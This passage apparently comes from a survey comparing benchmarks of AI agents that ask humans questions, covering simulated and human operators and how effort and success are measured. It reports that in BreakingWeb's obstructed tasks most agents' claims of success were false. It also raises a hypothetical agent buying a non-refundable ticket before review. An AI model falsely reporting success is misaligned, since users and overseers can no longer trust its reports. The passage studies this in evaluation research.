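| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had the facts, so nearly all its loss came from not obtaining them. It asked about 39% of the facts that mattered and 27% of the twins, a gap of 12 points. The next two models had gaps of 5 and 7 points. On 17 large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, and its gap fell to 3 points (24% against 21%).

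The first plan needs its own score because a test that scored only the final plan could credit a model for help it didn't ask for. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 because the operator rejected its bad plans. A web agent might buy a non-refundable ticket before anyone can reject its first plan.

The operator answers only questions about specific items, so "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. This rule stops an agent from collecting every fact at once, but it also makes the test harder than a conversation with a real person. Most dispatchers would answer that question by mentioning the van that has to be back by 10:00. With dozens of vehicles or flights to ask about, 15 messages is a tight limit, so some of the loss on the large problems may come from this rule rather than poor judgment.

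### What counts as effort, and what counts as success

The five tests measure different things under similar names:

| Test | Who played the human | Main measure of success | Measure of human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot | Three of its authors | Task completed | Actions on the page |
| BreakingWeb | People working alone | Correct records on the site | Time and browser events |
| HAS-Bench | A language model | Every part of the task passed | Human steps and turns |
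| JarvisBench | A language model | Weighted score out of 100 | Requests |
| Ask2Decide | A language model | Loss of the first plan | Questions |

Suppose the traveller watches the agent for four minutes, takes a second to answer one question ("Newark"), and spends another minute reading the fare conditions before she approves the payment. She has taken no action on the airline's pages, responded to two requests, and spent five minutes. An agent could improve on any one of these measures while getting worse on another. For example, combining six small questions into one long form would reduce the number of requests but could take her longer to answer.

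Counting steps also hides differences between users. Wu and colleagues tested three personalities for the simulated human in each area and kept everything else the same. In bargaining, GPT-4.1's pass rate varied by 63 points between personalities, although the human's share of the steps varied by at most 4. The paper is also inconsistent about this share for GPT-4.1 on coding tasks at A3, giving 32.2% in a table and 22% in the text.

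The success measures differ in how easily they can count a failed task as a success. CowPilot records a task as successful if the agent reports success, unless the user corrects the report. In BreakingWeb's obstructed tasks, between 54% and 85% of the six main agents' reports of success were false. Checking the site's records avoids this problem, but it requires a website that the researchers control and doesn't measure whether the user is pleased with the result. PlowPilot's trial collected people's ratings but didn't check the bookings.

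### Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

When a language model plays the human, the measured benefit depends partly on how helpful that model is. The most helpful simulated users, such as the one in Magentic-UI's experiment that had access to written solution steps, serve as an answer key for the agent. The simulated users in HAS-Bench and JarvisBench are more realistic, but they still reply whenever the agent asks and have their preferences ready.

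To check how much this matters, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, on 22 of their tasks. They compared the results with those of an ordinary simulated operator, a language model given the same facts and rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did the planning in both cases.

| | People | Ordinary simulated operator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a reply | 24 characters | 35 characters |
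| Withheld the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% |
| First plan impossible to carry out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plan impossible to carry out | 7.6% | 6.1% |

After a bad plan, people often said only that it was wrong, while the simulated operator nearly always explained why. One would expect these explanations to make agents look better than they are, and the final plans were slightly better with the simulated operator than with people. The first plans, however, were clearly worse. The simulation erred in both directions in the same experiment, so no single correction would fix the scores.

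The researchers then built a second simulated operator, CalOp, that copies how people replied. It gives shorter answers and withholds the correcting fact 48% of the time. Across 11 measures of how operators reply, CalOp differs from people about half as much on average as the ordinary version does. Part of this agreement arises because CalOp was built with data from nine of the 19 people it is compared with.

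CalOp sounds more like a person than the ordinary operator does, but this did not clearly make it better for testing agents. The planning agent's final plans were optimal in 81.5% of cases with people, 83.3% with the ordinary operator and 77.3% with CalOp, differences within the margin of error. The results for first plans are more worrying because they provide the benchmark's main score. In a later test on 24 tasks, including the 22 that people had done, 16 first plans were impossible to carry out when CalOp was the operator, compared with 14 for the ordinary operator. Even if both extra tasks were among CalOp's 16 failures, that leaves 14 of 22, or 64%, nearly twice the 32.9% with people. This comparison is rough because the later test used a different solver and one run per task. Still, the high failure rates in the main results may be partly due to CalOp as well as to the agents' questions.

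The participants in the human sessions weren't dispatchers or nurses. They read the hidden facts from notes, could see whether a plan would work, and could get hints about which note a question concerned. The sessions are therefore good evidence of how people phrase answers, but not of whether a traveller would remember her meeting, know her own preferences or bother to reply.

Simulated users are much more reliable for comparing agents than for estimating how much human involvement helps. If two agents face the same simulated user and one learns far more of the facts that matter, it probably asks better questions, although Seshadri and colleagues found that success rates shift with the model playing the user. An estimated gain such as 24 points from 0.70 requests holds only if the user sees each request in time and answers it usefully. If a real user did so half the time and the other requests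 changed nothing, the gain would be about 12 points for the same number of interruptions, and the efficiency would fall from 0.34 to 0.17.
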